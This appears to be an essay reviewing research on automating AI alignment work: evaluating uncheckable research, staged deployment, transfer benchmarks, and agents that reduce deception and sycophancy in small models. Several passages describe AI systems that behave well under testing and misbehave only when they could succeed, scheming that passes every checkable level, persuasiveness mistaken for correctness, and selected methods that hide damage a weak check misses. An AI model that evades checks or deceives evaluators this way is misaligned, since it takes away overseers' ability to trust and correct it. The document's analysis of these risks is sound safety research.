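He illustrates this with a detective who hears a suspect's alibi. The story is detailed and consistent, and the detective believes it partly because he doubts that the suspect could invent such a story. If the suspect were superintelligent, the same story would be much weaker evidence. Evaluators therefore need to know about the process that produced the research as well as the research itself, especially when they can't check the research directly.

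Carlsmith accepts much of Bowkis and colleagues' case. He agrees that assessing a system's safety is partly conceptual work, since it requires combining many experimental results into one estimate of risk. He concedes that a bad judgment in a safety assessment may leave no chance to try again, while in another science it usually wastes some effort. His comparison with ordinary science is therefore convincing for individual experiments but much less so for the final decision to deploy.

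The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether better experiments can improve that decision. Carlsmith proposes automating experimental research first and using it to test ways of checking conceptual work. Researchers could build a simple simulated civilisation, ask AI systems to forecast its future, and then run the simulation to check the forecasts. This would provide ground truth for a kind of forecasting that normally lacks it, but success in a simple simulated world may not carry over to ours.

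### Can gradual progress make the direct test safe?

Another reply is that the direct test can happen in stages. A reader's comment on *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* points out that AI progress has been fast but continuous, with smaller gaps between models because developers release them more often. If that continues, each new system will be only slightly more capable than one people have already used. The developer can give it a few permissions, watch what happens, and then give it more, much as drug researchers start volunteers on a low dose.

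Suppose a new system completes 3,000 tasks with limited permissions and causes no serious incident. If each task carries the same independent risk, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate of serious incidents is below one in 1,000. That is useful evidence about carelessness, because a careless system makes mistakes whether the stakes are high or low.

It is much weaker evidence about a system that would misbehave only when it could succeed. Such a system would complete all 3,000 tasks properly, so small tests help only if dangerous behaviour first appears in a milder form. The post lists continuity between models as one of the main disagreements in this debate.

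Small steps also mean more decisions. If each assessment has an independent 1% chance of approving a dangerous system, the chance of at least one such mistake in 20 generations is

1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18%

Some of those mistakes might be small enough to notice and reverse, which is the main reason to go slowly. A developer that deploys one system after another without stopping to learn from each gets little of this benefit.

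### From checkable skills to uncheckable ones

If the direct test is too dangerous and people can't reliably judge the work, the last resort is to infer an AI system's skill on uncheckable tasks from its skill on checkable ones. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of training an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will then be good at designing new ones, since both tasks require understanding why models are honest or dishonest. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the agent may only learn to predict the results of flawed tests. Researchers also can't measure whether the skill transferred unless they can evaluate the new tests the agent designs.

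On TasteVal, the best model outperformed human experts at designing experiments, while on TASTE, most models scored close to chance at judging safety proposals. The benchmarks differ in several ways, so the gap may not reflect a failure of transfer.

A model in TasteVal sees results after every experiment, while a model in TASTE gets no feedback. Jaffe and Sherburn also tried hiding the scoring method, which roughly halved the models' multipliers. The models mostly responded by building their own tests. Claude Opus 5.0 often used public data that resembled what it expected in the hidden test. The older Opus 4.5 usually set aside part of its training data, but its scores on that data often predicted its real scores poorly.

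Opus 5.0's compute multiplier was 8 times Opus 4.5's with the scoring method visible and about 9.5 times with it hidden. The newer model kept its advantage without feedback, which is mildly encouraging for transfer. But the comparison covers only two models and four tasks, and the hidden scores still measured something definite. Lack of feedback can't fully explain the TASTE results, because Pan and colleagues found leading models clearly above chance on Taste-Bench, which gives no feedback.

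The tasks also differ in type. Designing the next experiment to improve a language model may take different skills from judging whether a safety project is worth four months' work. Jaffe and Sherburn tested something in between by asking models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The models could see earlier scores from the same project. Repeating the last score would have given an average error of 0.61 on the researchers' scale, and random variation alone would cause an error of at least 0.21. The models have closed about half of the gap between those two figures. They can therefore predict some experimental results, though a result they can predict may still not be worth having.

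Another possible explanation is that some of the preference labels behind TASTE are wrong. *IdeaTaste* (2026) instead tests whether AI systems anticipate the problems and methods that researchers go on to choose. It describes this standard as a record of what researchers chose, not a measure of merit.

Experts in the study also judged proposals and papers without knowing which came from AI. Among those that didn't match the other group's choices, they rated the AI proposals as less feasible and less likely to succeed than the human papers. This suggests that the models differ from the humans in more than preference. But the comparison may have favoured the humans, because their ideas had already led to papers, and ideas that fail early often never do.

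Opus 5.0 was tested on both benchmarks and shows the same contrast. The contrast therefore can't be due only to TasteVal's top model, Opus 5.5, being newer than the models in the original TASTE results. The benchmarks also differ in feedback, task and labels, and any combination of these differences could explain it.

### Agents that fix measurable failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, chose a part of safety research that does have usable scores. They had AI agents try to reduce ten known failures in small open-weight models, including deception and flattering agreement with the user. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods, trying them, and sharing the results.

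Each failure had three to five benchmarks. The score on a benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 therefore counts as 0.5. The researchers combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, so a method that scored 0.6, 0.6 and 0 got 0 overall, where an ordinary average would have given it 0.4. This meant the agents couldn't succeed by improving their scores on some benchmarks and neglecting another.

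Twenty-eight safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' score was also the best of about 150. If 150 methods were equally good and chance moved each score by a standard deviation of three points, the highest score would typically be about eight points too high. But chance can't explain everything, because for all ten failures the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. That comparison didn't include the human ideas.

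In another experiment, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the released model. The experiment resembles one step of the plan in which each agent helps make its successor safe, except that the researchers had a score for every failure they wanted to fix.

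Chen, Wen and Kirchner warn in the web version of their study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. The benchmarks are only proxies for how a model will behave in use, and no benchmark exists for a failure that nobody has noticed.

Selection can leave damage that a check doesn't detect. The researchers rejected any method that clearly reduced a model's general abilities, but all ten winning methods lowered scores for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. They passed because the check used only 200 test questions, too few to reliably detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. This could happen without the agents intending it, because the check removed methods that did more damage and let these through.

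The study also included a small test of transfer, in which methods developed against several benchmarks still worked on an unseen one, but methods optimised for a single benchmark didn't carry over. Anyone training an agent on checkable research should therefore probably use many kinds of task. But the unseen benchmarks measured the same failures as the others, so they were much closer to the training tasks than a deployment decision would be.

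### What a test of transfer would need

To measure transfer, researchers need a task with a known answer that they can treat as uncheckable during training. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two kinds. In the first, which resembles sandwiching, non-specialists supervise the agent and specialists mark the results. The second is a backtest on finished research too recent for the agent to have seen. They also suggest testing how well an agent combines correlated evidence by asking it to predict sets of related events.

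The researchers should score correctness and persuasiveness separately. Suppose an agent trains on checkable problems and then draws conclusions from 200 unpublished studies. Specialists know which conclusions are right, but the non-specialist reviewers who approve or reject them do not.

| | Conclusions that are right | Conclusions that reviewers approve |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 60% |
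| After training, if judgment improved | 65% | 70% |
| After training, if only persuasiveness improved | 50% | 80% |

Someone who saw only the approval rates would prefer the agent that had merely become more persuasive. With 200 independent questions, a rise in correct conclusions from 50% to 60% would barely reach two standard errors, so a smaller test could easily miss a useful improvement.

Comparing one model before and after training would also be better than comparing many models. Newer models tend to do better at most things, so scores on two tasks can rise together even if practising one doesn't improve the other. A high general score doesn't guarantee good work either, since the six models that fell short in Hong's test included the two at the top of Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities.

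The test should also include a jump in difficulty. Carlsmith suggests training an AI system on level 1 physics problems and testing it on level 2, as evidence of how it will do on level 3, where nobody can check the answers. If performance holds up over several such jumps, there is more reason to expect it to hold up over the next. But an agent that has learned what convinces people may do well at levels 1 and 2, where convincing answers are usually right, and fail at level 3. Carlsmith also warns that the method doesn't work on a scheming system, which could behave well at every level people can check.

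Bowkis and colleagues think developers can currently test safety methods reliably only on models weaker than humans, partly because such models often reveal their intentions in their written reasoning. Experiments on these models can show whether judgment transfers from easy tasks to harder ones that specialists can still mark, but not whether it transfers to systems whose mistakes the specialists would miss.
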